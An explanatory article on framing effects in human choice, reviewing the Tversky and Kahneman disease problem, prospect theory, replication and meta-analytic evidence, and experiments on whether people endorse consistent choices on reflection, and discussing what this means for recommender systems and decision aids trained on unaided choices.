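# Framing effects and the use of intuitive choices in automated recommendations and decisions

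## What is a framing effect, and why does it matter for automated advice?

A framing effect is a change in judgement or choice caused by describing the same options or outcomes differently. Psychologists have studied framing effects since the early 1980s, mostly with short written problems about money, medicine and public health. Economists became interested because these effects conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. They also matter to people who build automated advice, because a video site or a savings app typically draws on records of past choices, each made under a particular wording. If a different wording would have led to different choices, the builders need a reason to follow the recorded ones.

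### The disease problem

The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. Both groups of students read the same cover story, but one group of 152 saw the outcomes described as lives saved, while the other group of 155 saw them described as deaths.

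| Programme | What the students read, in paraphrase | Survivors out of 600 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people saved for certain | 200 | 72% |
| B | One-third chance that all 600 live, two-thirds chance of saving nobody | 600 or 0 | 28% |
| C | 400 people die for certain | 200 | 22% |
| D | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die | 600 or 0 | 78% |

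Programme C is programme A reworded, since 600 − 400 = 200. Programmes B and D both offer a one-third chance of 600 survivors and a two-thirds chance of none, an average of ⅓ × 600 + ⅔ × 0 = 200. (The match depends on reading "200" as exactly 200, and *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) cites earlier work in which many participants took it to mean at least 200.) All four programmes therefore save the same number of people on average. A student could reasonably favour either the certain result or the gamble, but it is much harder to justify letting the wording decide between them.

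Yet support for the certain result fell from 72% to 22%. Each student saw only one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, the gap of 50 percentage points means that at least about half of the students would have chosen the other programme had they read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and later teams have reproduced it, according to the replication record in FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*.

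### Description invariance

The students' answers conflict with description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Theorists had already given up weaker axioms when the evidence went against them, but in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) thought that any theory of how people ought to choose must keep both invariance and dominance. Dominance is the principle that people should choose an option that is better than another in some respect and worse in none. Some researchers dispute that invariance is essential, because a speaker's choice of words can itself tell the listener something.

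Their definition lets the decision-maker judge which descriptions are equivalent. If a person would, on reflection, regard two descriptions as presenting the same problem, both should lead to the same choice, "even without the benefit of such reflection".

Ignoring the principle can cost money. In another of the 1981 problems, 150 students faced two decisions at once. They chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss, a pair only 3% chose, give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to 86 other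 people, all of them chose the better one.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky had already published an account of risky choice in *Prospect Theory* (1979), which they later applied to these results. In this account, a person first edits the options into a simpler form, then evaluates the edited versions and chooses the one with the highest value.

People evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, a state of affairs they treat as neutral. Wording can move that point. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) explained the disease problem this way in *Choices, Values, and Frames*. In the "saved" version, the reference point is that the disease kills all 600 people, so every survivor is a gain. In the "die" version, the reference point is that nobody dies of the disease, so every death is a loss.

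The theory then uses a value function to describe how much a gain or loss matters. Each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, so the step from gaining $100 to gaining $200 feels larger than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. Losses also matter more than gains of equal size, which is called loss aversion. In one sample of undergraduates, most would not risk losing $10 on a coin toss unless they could win at least $30.

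A made-up function with this shape is enough to reproduce the reversal. Let a gain of *x* lives be worth √*x*, and let a loss of *x* lives be worth −2√*x*. Then:

- Programme A is worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and programme B is worth ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2. The certain result wins.
- Programme C is worth −2√400 = −40, and programme D is worth ⅔ × (−2√600) ≈ −32.7. The gamble wins, being less bad.

For gains, the function produces risk aversion, a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with an equal or better average. For losses, it produces risk seeking, a preference for a gamble over a sure outcome that is as good or better on average. The preferences in this example result from the function's curve, since each pair of programmes would tie if value rose and fell in a straight line. Loss aversion doesn't change the choice here. Without the factor of 2, programmes C and D have values of −20 and about −16.3,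 so the gamble is still preferred.

The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which give moderate and high probabilities too little weight relative to certainty. This makes a sure gain even more attractive and a sure loss even more repellent. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were entitled to their own values, so they did not regard caution about gains or risk-taking about losses as a mistake in itself. The problem is that the same outcome, in which 200 people survive, can be described as a gain or a loss.

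### Framing without a gamble

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which the wording presents the outcomes of a sure option and a gamble as gains or as losses. In attribute framing, the wording describes a single feature of an item positively or negatively, as with 85% survival or 15% mortality. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) drew this distinction in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* and also identified a third type, goal framing, which concerns how persuasive a message is. They thought the literature looked inconsistent because researchers had studied different processes under one name.

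The usual example of attribute framing is minced beef. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth found that consumers rated beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". The gap narrowed after they tasted the meat. The ratings involved no gamble, so attitudes to risk cannot explain the effect, and a remedy that works for one kind of framing may not work for another.

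Describing the same outcomes as survival rates or death rates can also change which treatment people choose. Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper includes a study of two treatments for lung cancer. Out of 100 surgery patients, 90 survived the operation and its aftermath and 34 were alive after five years. Out of 100 radiation patients, all survived the treatment and 22 were alive after five years. Of the respondents who read these figures as survival rates, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read them as death rates. Experienced physicians were as susceptible to the framing as clinic patients, so collecting training data from experts may not avoid the problem.

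### Choices, preferences and targets

The answers in all these studies are unaided choices, meaning choices or judgements that people make without help, explanation or a chance to reconsider. Many authors call them intuitive and attribute them to "System 1", their name for fast, effortless thinking, as opposed to the slower, more analytic "System 2". The labels are convenient shorthand for quick and careful thinking, and the argument does not depend on their being a theory of the brain. They are also not a reliable guide to who will be influenced by a frame. In two experiments with 190 and 316 participants, *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* found that no measure of thinking style predicted whether a person's choice would follow the frame.

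A considered preference is what a person would want after informed and careful thought. Nobody can observe one directly. The closest thing a researcher can record is a reconsidered choice, which a person makes after seeing that their earlier choices conflict and having the chance to revise them. A reconsidered choice is evidence of the person's considered preference, but it may not match it.

Economists more often work with revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do by assuming that people choose what they want. This assumption is sometimes harmless, as when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) contrast that child with a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers rate such stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice may reflect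 confusion about risk as much as a taste for it.

Relying on stated preferences, which people report when asked, does not fully solve this problem. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human bias in algorithm design* that people often cannot explain their preferences. The wording of a survey question can also affect the answer, and a hasty answer is as much an unaided choice as a click.

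A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items such as posts, films or products for a user. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes how a social media company collects data on which posts a user has liked or interacted with, uses the data to predict what that user will interact with next, and sorts the feed by the prediction. The measured behaviour (clicks, likes, shares, viewing time) is called engagement. A decision aid helps a person with one specific choice, for example by explaining what each treatment or credit card involves or by forecasting a risk, and leaves the decision to that person.

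The builders of any system must choose a target, the quantity they want it to predict or maximise. The target often stands in for something else. Kleinberg et al. observe that a recommender system predicts clicks while its makers hope to identify preferences, and that software for reading X-rays predicts what a radiologist said on the day while its makers hope for the radiologist's reflective judgement. A system can score well on its target and still do poorly at what its makers wanted.

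Morewedge and colleagues describe how this could go wrong with retirement savings. People save more when the deductions come out of future pay rises than when they come out of present income. An algorithm with data from only one of these arrangements would register a preference for saving more or for saving little, depending on which arrangement it was. This is a looser case than the disease problem, because the two arrangements are not strictly the same option in different words. But the same mechanism applies, because a system cannot detect the influence of a context that never varies in its data.

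### The reflection argument

From here it is a short step to the view that automated advice should not copy unaided choices. The argument runs as follows:

1. People's choices change with the frame. (Empirical.)
2. On reflection, people would disregard the frame. (Empirical, although it concerns what people would do under conditions that may never arise.)
3. Automated advice should serve what people want on reflection. (Normative.)
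4. So unaided choices are a poor target for automated advice. (A normative conclusion, which rests on all three premises.)

The second premise comes from the 1981 paper, in which Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to viewpoints in a mountain range. A traveller who sees the relative height of two peaks appear to reverse as the path turns will conclude that some of these impressions are wrong, even without knowing which peak is taller. Similarly, they wrote, people with a definite preference "would wish their preferences to be independent of frame". They added that people are often unsure how to resolve an inconsistency, and that in the disease problem it is not obvious which preference to give up.

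Under the definition of invariance, reflection only has to show a person that two descriptions fit the same problem. For this argument to hold, reflection must also lead the person to want to make the same choice under both.

A recent statement of the third premise comes from Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*. They want algorithms to guide people towards what they would have chosen had they carefully processed all the information available at the time. In their notation, *D*(*X*) is the choice a person actually makes in circumstances *X*, *D*\*(*X*) is the choice that person would make on full consideration, and the error is the difference between them:

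ε(*X*) = *D*(*X*) − *D*\*(*X*)

They argue that a conventional recommender system is built on the assumption that the error is zero on average after accounting for the features of the person and the choice. This would mean that people's choices may be noisy but are not systematically biased.

Framing effects cast doubt on that assumption, and the disease problem gives a rough measure of how much. If the second premise is true, some fixed share of the students would want the certain programme on reflection, whichever version they had read. The recorded shares were 72% and 22%. These are 50 points apart, so at least one of them must differ from the fixed share by 25 points or more. A system that perfectly predicted the answers to that version would reproduce the whole error.

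## How strong is the evidence for framing effects?

Researchers have repeated the disease problem many times, and the effect nearly always appears, although at about half its original size. The main dispute is over the cause. The usual wording of the sure option mentions only some of the 600 people, and the effect shrinks when the wording accounts for all of them.

### The size of the effect

Psychologists usually measure such effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). For a choice between two options, a common conversion turns *d* into a gap between percentages:

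gap ≈ *d* / √(*d*² + 4)

A *d* of 0.60 gives 0.60 / √4.36 ≈ 0.29, or a difference of 29 percentage points. If choices are evenly split overall, about 64% of one group and 36% of the other take the sure option.

In an early meta-analysis, published in 1998, Anton Kühberger pooled more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.31. In 2018, Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended the analysis and found an effect of 0.52 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results and reject the rest. Such corrections usually lower an estimate, so selective publishing probably does not explain the effect. The effect size still varied widely with study design, from 0.16 to 0.91.

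A large replication avoids selective publishing because the organisers report every result. For the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues ran the same set of short experiments in 36 samples, 11 of them outside the United States (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). The disease problem produced a *d* of 0.60 among 6,271 people. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and never significant in the opposite direction. Many samples had only 80 to 100 people, so we would expect a few non-significant results even if the effect is real. The effect did not differ detectably between online and laboratory participants, or between samples in the United States and abroad.

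| Source | Evidence | *d* | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman (1981) | 307 students | 1.13 | 50 points |
| Kühberger (1998) | Over 100 studies, about 30,000 people | 0.31 | 15 points |
| Steiger and Kühberger (2018) | Extended analysis, corrected for publication bias | 0.52 | 25 points |
| Klein and colleagues (2014) | 36 samples, 6,271 people | 0.60 | 29 points |

The effect doesn't depend on the details of the disease story either. DeKay and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, split participants among many tiny experiments that varied the subject (human lives, animals, crops or money), the amounts, the probabilities and the layout. The gap averaged about 26 points. Probability may matter more than the other details. Gosling and Moutier (2017), in *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, looked at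 each participant's first choice. When the chance of winning was high, 29% gambled under the gain wording and 79% under the loss wording. When the chance was low, the shares were 46% and 42%, which is no framing effect. That study had fewer than 100 participants, however.

A different problem from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper is also recorded as successfully replicated. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) asked 7,228 people whether they would travel to another branch of a shop for a discount. About 49% said they would if the discount was on a cheap item, and 32% if it was on an expensive one. This is a looser kind of framing because the two versions describe different purchases.

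Nearly all of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices. Kühberger and colleagues (2002) ran a version with real money and found the usual pattern for larger payoffs, but with small payoffs people tended to gamble regardless of the wording. Designers of automated advice therefore cannot assume that a 29-point gap will also appear in minor everyday choices.

### A failed replication during the pandemic

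Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, tested a version of the disease problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it no longer seemed far-fetched. In a US election survey in September and October 2020, 1,000 respondents imagined running pandemic policy for their state, where lifting all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week, and chose between two slower ways of reopening. Support for the certain option differed by only about 5 percentage points between the "saved" and "deaths" wordings. The difference was not statistically significant, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about three to one.

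Gaines's figures give little support to the idea that people resist framing when a decision feels serious. The gap between frames was 20 points (66% against 46%) among the 134 respondents who said that a friend, relative or colleague had died of COVID, and about 6 points among the 353 who said otherwise. The first group was too small for its gap to reach significance, but the theory would predict a smaller gap in that group.

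Gaines's wording may partly explain why his results differed from those of 1981. His "saved" version referred to "200 of those 600 people", which made it easier to notice the other 400. He doubted that this was the main reason, because the answers to his "deaths" version differed even more from the 1981 ones.

Other teams tested the problem during the same year and mostly replicated the effect. Gaines compared his result with 11 estimates from six other articles. Most were at least as large as the Many Labs figure, but none was as large as the 1981 figure. Naming COVID rather than an invented disease made little difference. Im and Chen (2022) also found an effect about as large as the Many Labs figure in survey data from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. Gaines's result is best treated as a low estimate among many higher ones, and nobody has a firm explanation for it.

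### Does the sure option leave something out?

In the disease problem, the description of the gamble includes both possible outcomes, but the description of the sure option is incomplete. "200 people will be saved" omits the other 400, and "400 people will die" omits the other 200. Kühberger has argued since the 1990s that this difference produces much of the framing effect. In several small experiments, the effect disappeared when the description of the sure option included both groups.

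Leaving out part of the gamble's description also has large effects. Kühberger and Tanner (2010) gave 558 people four environmental problems with the same structure as the disease problem. With the usual wording, 30% gambled in the positive version and 61% in the negative one. When the description left out the zero outcome (that nobody is saved, or that nobody dies), 52% and 48% gambled, respectively. When it included only the zero outcome, 23% and 78% did. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, confirmed the main results with 1,119 participants in China.

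These results are hard for prospect theory to explain, because it gives saving nobody a value of zero, so deleting the mention of that outcome should change nothing. Fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account, explains them better. According to this theory, people reduce numbers to a simple gist. The sure option becomes "some people are saved" and the gamble becomes "some are saved or none are", so the sure option looks better. In the loss version, "some die" looks worse than "some die or none do". When the zero outcome isn't mentioned, both options have the same gist, which gives people no reason to prefer either one.

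David Mandel, another psychologist, thought that the "at least 200" reading could explain the effect if people also take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The first reading allows for 200 to 600 survivors, and the second for none to 200. The two sure options would then not be equivalent, so someone who read the problem this way would have a good reason to choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

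Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly". With the standard wording, 58% chose the sure option in the gain version and 26% in the loss version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. In another experiment, the standard effect appeared among people who read the number as a minimum but not among those who read it as exact.

The first of these results did not hold up well. Mandel had only about 38 people in each condition, and the reduction from 32 points to 16 was not significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" added. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom version, where, across two years and 250 students, 63% chose to save 200 people for certain and 25% chose to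 let 400 die. Mandel disputed the replication in a reply, but "at least" seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

However, the test does not rule out Kühberger's objection. "Exactly 200 people will be saved" gives a precise number but still doesn't mention the people who will die.

In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) examined the omissions systematically. An option can mention its good side, its bad side or both, so there are nine ways to describe a sure option and a gamble together. Pairing each of the nine gain wordings with each of the nine loss wordings gives 81 comparisons. They tested all 81 with 906 online participants and 521 students. Differences in what the descriptions mentioned explained much of the variation in choices, but a considerable framing effect remained after the design balanced the omissions.

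Only 97 of those participants saw complete descriptions of both options, so DeKay repeated the experiment with 1,697 US adults. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, used problems about disease, drought, investment and wildfire. These are the shares who gambled under four of the comparisons:

| What the options mention | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap |
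|---|---|---|---|
| Usual problem: half of the sure outcome, all of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Everything, for both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |
| Gain: good side of the sure option, bad side of the gamble. Loss: the reverse | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 points |
| Gain: bad side of the sure option, good side of the gamble. Loss: the reverse | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 points |

Selective description can therefore triple the usual effect or turn it around. Complete description removes more than half of it, but not all.

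DeKay's explanation for the remaining effect starts from a scoring rule. An option scores +1 if its description mentions only the good side, −1 if it mentions only the bad side and 0 if it mentions both, and people lean towards the option with the higher score. Complete descriptions all score 0, so the rule alone predicts no effect for them. DeKay supposed, however, that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less grim than "no people will be saved". In the model that fits best, the milder phrase scores −0.23 instead of −1. A complete sure option in the gain version then scores halfway between +1 and −0.23, or about +0.39, and its counterpart in the loss version scores −0.39. The predicted effect is therefore about 39% as large as the usual one, close to the observed 9.9 points out of 23.7. DeKay had not preregistered this adjustment, although it also fitted the 2024 data better than the rival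 models he compared.

The usual disease problem overstates how far people violate description invariance, because part of the gap arises from the two wordings leaving out different facts. The complete versions are a fairer test, and people's choices still differ by about 10 points between them. At least one wording must therefore produce an error of at least about 5 points, compared with 25 in the original experiment.

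### How many people switch?

All the gaps so far come from comparing one group with another. They reveal how far the average moves, but not how many individuals would change their answer. Suppose that 65 out of 100 people would choose the sure option in the "saved" version and 35 out of 100 in the "die" version, which is close to the usual result. Both columns below fit those figures:

| What each person would choose | Fewest switchers | Most switchers |
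|---|---|---|
| Sure option both times | 35 | 0 |
| Gamble both times | 35 | 0 |
| Sure option if "saved", gamble if "die" | 30 | 65 |
| Gamble if "saved", sure option if "die" | 0 | 35 |
| **Total who switch** | **30** | **100** |

The 30-point gap is a minimum for the share of people whose choices depend on the wording, because some people may go against the usual pattern, and each of them cancels out someone who follows it. DeKay warns against assuming that his group results hold for individuals. Similarly, a company that shows half its users one wording and half another learns the average effect, but not which users the wording swayed.

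Researchers can better estimate how many people switch their choice by giving the same people both versions. *No group differences in Traditional Economics Measures of loss aversion* used this method with people with and without bipolar I disorder. Across both groups, 36% gambled in the "save" version and 67% in the "die" version, so at least 31% switched. The two groups did not differ detectably in how many switched.

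Repeated gambles show a similar effect. In *Who's been framed?*, participants saw a sum such as £150 and chose between a gamble and a sure amount. The experimenters described the sure amount as either money kept or money lost. When choosing for themselves, participants gambled on 36% of trials with the "keep" wording and 61% with the "lose" wording. The gap narrowed from 24 percentage points to 18 when they chose for someone else. These are averages over many trials, so they could reflect a small shift in everyone or a large shift in a few people.

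Framing can also shift a person's preference without reversing it, as when someone favours the gamble more strongly in one version but chooses the same option in both. *Individual differences in a within-subjects risky-choice framing study* distinguished these shifts from full reversals. Personal traits rarely predicted full reversals, but people who were averse to risk or inclined to intuitive thinking were more likely to show some shift in the direction of the frame.

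When the same people see both versions, they may notice the similarity and make their answers match, which would hide some of the effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) found signs of this. People who scored high on a measure of how much they enjoy thinking were as susceptible as others to the first version they saw, but they were more consistent across the two. In a separate experiment, asking people to justify their choices did not reduce the effect. Switching rates can also overstate the effect, because some people would change their answer even if they saw the same version twice. Researchers need to measure this background inconsistency to tell how much of the switching is due to wording.

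What people want to do once they recognise the two versions as the same problem is a further question.

### Attribute framing

In the minced beef study, the "lean" label led people to judge the meat less greasy and better tasting. People also rate a basketball player more highly when they read the percentage of shots made rather than missed. A common explanation is that a positive label brings positive associations to mind.

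There is less evidence than for risky choice, with fewer meta-analyses. A meta-analysis of 25 food studies by Dolgopolova and colleagues (2021) found an overall *d* of 0.47 in favour of positive wording. The effect was large on attitudes (0.82) but close to zero on intentions (0.05). This difference matters for automated advice because a system that learns from ratings could learn a strong effect of the label even where the label barely changes what people intend to buy.

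The two kinds of framing may also be more alike than the standard classification suggests. Kühberger and Gradl (2013) asked people to rate the sure option and the gamble separately. The frame changed people's ratings of the sure option but had little effect on their ratings of the gamble. The disease problem might then be a case of attribute framing, in which the sure option has a positive or negative label and is presented alongside a gamble.

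The evidence for goal framing is much weaker. In meta-analyses, stressing the benefits of acting rather than the disadvantages of not acting changes a message's persuasiveness by only around 0.10 or less. By contrast, McDonald and colleagues (2021) found a moderate effect of 0.50 in studies of moral judgement that compared separate groups.

### Framing and social priming

Framing research developed alongside research on social priming, the idea that a passing cue such as a flag or a picture of money can shift a person's opinions without their noticing. Both once seemed to show that human judgement is easily swayed, but how well their findings have held up since then differs greatly.

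The Many Labs project tested framing and priming on the same participants. In one priming experiment, people estimated the time of day in four photographs and then answered political questions. For half of them, two of the photographs contained an American flag. The original study had reported that the flag made people more conservative, with a *d* of 0.50. Klein and colleagues found 0.03. In the other priming experiment, a faint picture of $100 bills behind the questions was supposed to increase support for the existing social system. The original effect was 0.80, and the replication found −0.02. Careless participants or poor equipment probably don't explain these failures, because the disease problem produced an effect of 0.60 in the same sessions.

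Another wording effect replicated even more strongly than the disease problem. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans said "no" when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. In the Many Labs replication, the effect was *d* = 1.96, three times the original.

In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) argues that the contrast between the two should change how people interpret framing effects. He thinks people hold several stable intuitions that contradict one another. If any small cue could move a judgement, framing effects would instead be one more sign that judgements are unstable. He reports that the sure option seems right to him in one version of the disease problem and the gamble in the other, but it also seems impossible that the right answer could differ between them.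 He has all three intuitions at once, much as a visual illusion persists after the viewer knows it is one.

If Knobe is right, a larger dataset will not solve the problem that framing effects pose for automated advice, because people's stable responses to a particular wording do not average out as random wavering would.

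## Do people who see both descriptions want to choose the same way?

Many do, but a large minority do not, and the split depends on the problem and on how researchers ask the question. The second premise of the reflection argument depends on the answer. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who saw that their answers to the disease problem conflicted were typically puzzled. After rereading both versions, these people still wanted the certain programme in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version, but they also wanted to give the same answer to both. In his 2002 Nobel Prize autobiography, Kahneman repeated that people who are susceptible to framing effects wish they could avoid them.

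However, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that Kahneman and Tversky did not report how many people they had questioned or how many of them thought the conflict was an error. The omission is serious because, by Kahneman and Tversky's own definition, people who decide after careful thought that the wording justifies different choices are not violating invariance.

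### Comparing two versions of a problem

In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) had 31 psychology students answer nine pairs of problems on a computer, never showing the two versions of a problem in succession. Frisch then showed them both versions together and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same or differently.

On the disease problem, 65% of the students answered the two versions differently, but only 10% of all the students said the versions called for different treatment. Even if that entire 10% answered the versions differently, that leaves 55% of the students, or about 85% of those who answered differently, who did not defend doing so. This is the best evidence for Kahneman and Tversky's claim, although it comes from about 20 people. The students also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so some may have shifted slightly without changing sides.

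The results were very different for other problems. In one, students named the most they would pay for a beer that a friend offered to fetch, from a fancy hotel in one version and a run-down grocery in the other. In Frisch's table, 55% gave different prices and 60% thought the prices should differ. In another problem, a tennis player develops tennis elbow, and about three-quarters of the students thought that having paid $300 for a club membership should affect how often the person plays. Frisch called the disease problem a "true" framing effect and these others "pseudo" framing effects, because people meant to treat the versions differently.

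Only two of Frisch's nine pairs changed nothing but the wording: the disease problem, and a petrol price with either a surcharge for credit or a discount for cash. These pairs had the lowest shares of students who defended treating the two versions differently, at 10% and 0%. In the other seven pairs, where more than the wording changed, the shares ran from 23% to 80%. Psychologists often call all of these framing effects, so the answer to whether people reject framing effects depends heavily on which ones a researcher picks.

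Frisch's later experiments, published in 1993, gave less support to the premise. McKenzie and colleagues report that, among people who showed the effect on the disease problem, 69% in one experiment but only 47% in a second said that the two versions should be treated the same way.

LeBoeuf and Shafir recorded what people chose instead of what they thought was right. They gave 292 Princeton students both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and new names for the programmes. About 72% chose the same programme both times, roughly 21% gambled only in the "die" version, and 7% gambled only in the "saved" version, for a net gap of 14 points. The gap in the students' first answers was 32 points, since 25% gambled if they saw the "saved" version first and 57% if they saw the "die" version first. Many students therefore seem to have repeated a first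 answer that the wording had helped to produce, perhaps because they wanted to be consistent or simply remembered what they had said.

### Do arguments change people's minds?

If a principle of rational choice is sound, people should accept it more readily the better they understand it. Slovic and Tversky proposed this test in 1974. McKenzie and colleagues applied it to framing in three experiments but did not report the sample sizes.

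The first concerned a patient whose doctor could describe a treatment either as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. A pie chart made it obvious that the two descriptions matched. Participants read an argument that the wording should make no difference, an argument that a doctor's choice of words can reveal the doctor's opinion, both, or neither. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the wording influence her. The arguments made no significant difference.

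In the second experiment, participants rated how lean some minced beef was after reading "85% lean" and again after reading "15% fat". For 45% of participants, the two ratings differed. The researchers then showed the two descriptions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and invited participants to change their ratings. Only 15% did, so at most a third of those whose ratings had differed revised them. Participants also scored how reasonable it was to give different ratings, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Those whose ratings had differed gave it 6.4, and the rest gave it 3.3. After everyone had read arguments on both sides, those scores rose to 6.6 and 4.4, and only 2% revised their ratings of the beef.

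The third experiment used a version of the disease problem. In the gain version, 71% of participants chose the sure option, compared with 55% in the loss version. About 20% chose it only in the gain version. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), these participants rated giving different answers to the two versions at 1.3 on average, and the others rated it at 0.1. Neither of the two arguments presented to participants had much effect. One was that the outcomes were identical, and the other was that a hard problem can have more than one reasonable answer and that different descriptions can bring out different goals.

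These results count against the strong wish for consistency that Kahneman and Tversky reported, but less strongly than they seem to. People can call different answers reasonable without wanting to give them, and those who have just given two different answers have a motive to defend them. The beef score of 6.4 is barely above the midpoint. The figures for the disease problem include only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments. McKenzie and colleagues advise caution because other wordings of the arguments might have worked better.

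### From descriptions to axioms

Larger and better-controlled experiments have examined other principles of rational choice. Most of these belong to expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of risky choice, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability.

| Axiom | Example |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | Someone who picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. |
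| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Someone who picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie still picks soup when the pie runs out. |
| First-order stochastic dominance | Someone picks a 30% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $10. |
| Independence | Someone who prefers a sure $5 to a certain gamble also prefers a coin toss for the $5 to a coin toss for that gamble. |
| Branch independence | Two gambles both pay $5 if a die shows six. Raising that shared prize to $20 in both does not change which one a person prefers. |
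| Consistency | Someone who picks A over B picks A again when the same choice returns. |
| Reduction of compound lotteries | Someone treats a coin toss that wins a second coin toss for $100 like a 25% chance of $100. |

These axioms are different from description invariance, and rejecting one of them is not the same as endorsing a framing effect. Someone might break the independence axiom because she would hate to gamble away a sure prize. That reason concerns the outcomes, so she could act on it however they were described. A person could also obey every axiom in the table under both the "saved" and "die" wordings, yet choose differently between the two. The experiments on axioms mainly show how people deal with conflicts among their own choices. Reduction of compound lotteries comes closest to framing, because it concerns two ways of presenting the same chances.

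Kenneth MacCrimmon ran an early experiment of this kind in 1968. Business executives made choices, read arguments for and against several axioms, and then discussed them with him for about half an hour. Most of their choices agreed with the axioms either at the start or after the discussion. According to *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), later researchers worried that an experimenter could unintentionally steer people in such a conversation.

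Slovic and Tversky used written arguments instead. One of their problems was the Allais paradox, which in its usual form starts with a choice between a sure $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the sure million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options leaves an 11% chance of $1 million against a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people then choose the chance at $5 million. This switch violates the independence axiom, because the same chance of $1 million was removed from both options.

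Few of Slovic and Tversky's participants changed their choices after reading an argument against them. In a second experiment, participants found the argument for breaking the axiom more convincing than the argument for obeying it, even though most of them had obeyed it in the Allais problem. The evidence was thin because the choices were hypothetical and, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026), only 29 people took part. But Humphrey and Kruse repeated the exercise to modern standards in 2024 and 2025, and Herweg and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse's participants also tended to keep the choices that broke the axiom.

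### The reconsideration procedure

Benjamin and colleagues avoided arguments altogether and showed people only their own choices. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. The same decision came up in several formats, for instance as a gamble in two stages and as the equivalent gamble in one stage. The procedure then worked as follows:

1. A computer found two answers that conflicted under one of the axioms and put both on the screen.
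2. The student said whether it made sense to have the same choice in both questions or different choices.
3. A student who wanted the same choice said which answer to keep. Leaving both answers alone or reversing both was still possible.
4. The computer looked for sets of choices that ran in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) and invited the student to rank the options.
5. The whole sequence ran a second time.

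Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and started over. Their inconsistency rate fell from 22.4% of possible cases at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second. Circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%, and violations of reduction of compound lotteries, the axiom most like description invariance, fell from 26.1% to 8.9%.

In placebo cases, students also saw a computer prompt to reconsider two answers that already agreed. They changed these answers only 1.9% of the time, but revised conflicting answers to agree 46.0% of the time.

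One kind of conflict was about as common at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). Some students chose differently at a later stage of an investment plan depending on whether they had themselves turned down a safe option earlier. This is mildly reassuring about the method, because merely pressing people to be consistent should have reduced this conflict too.

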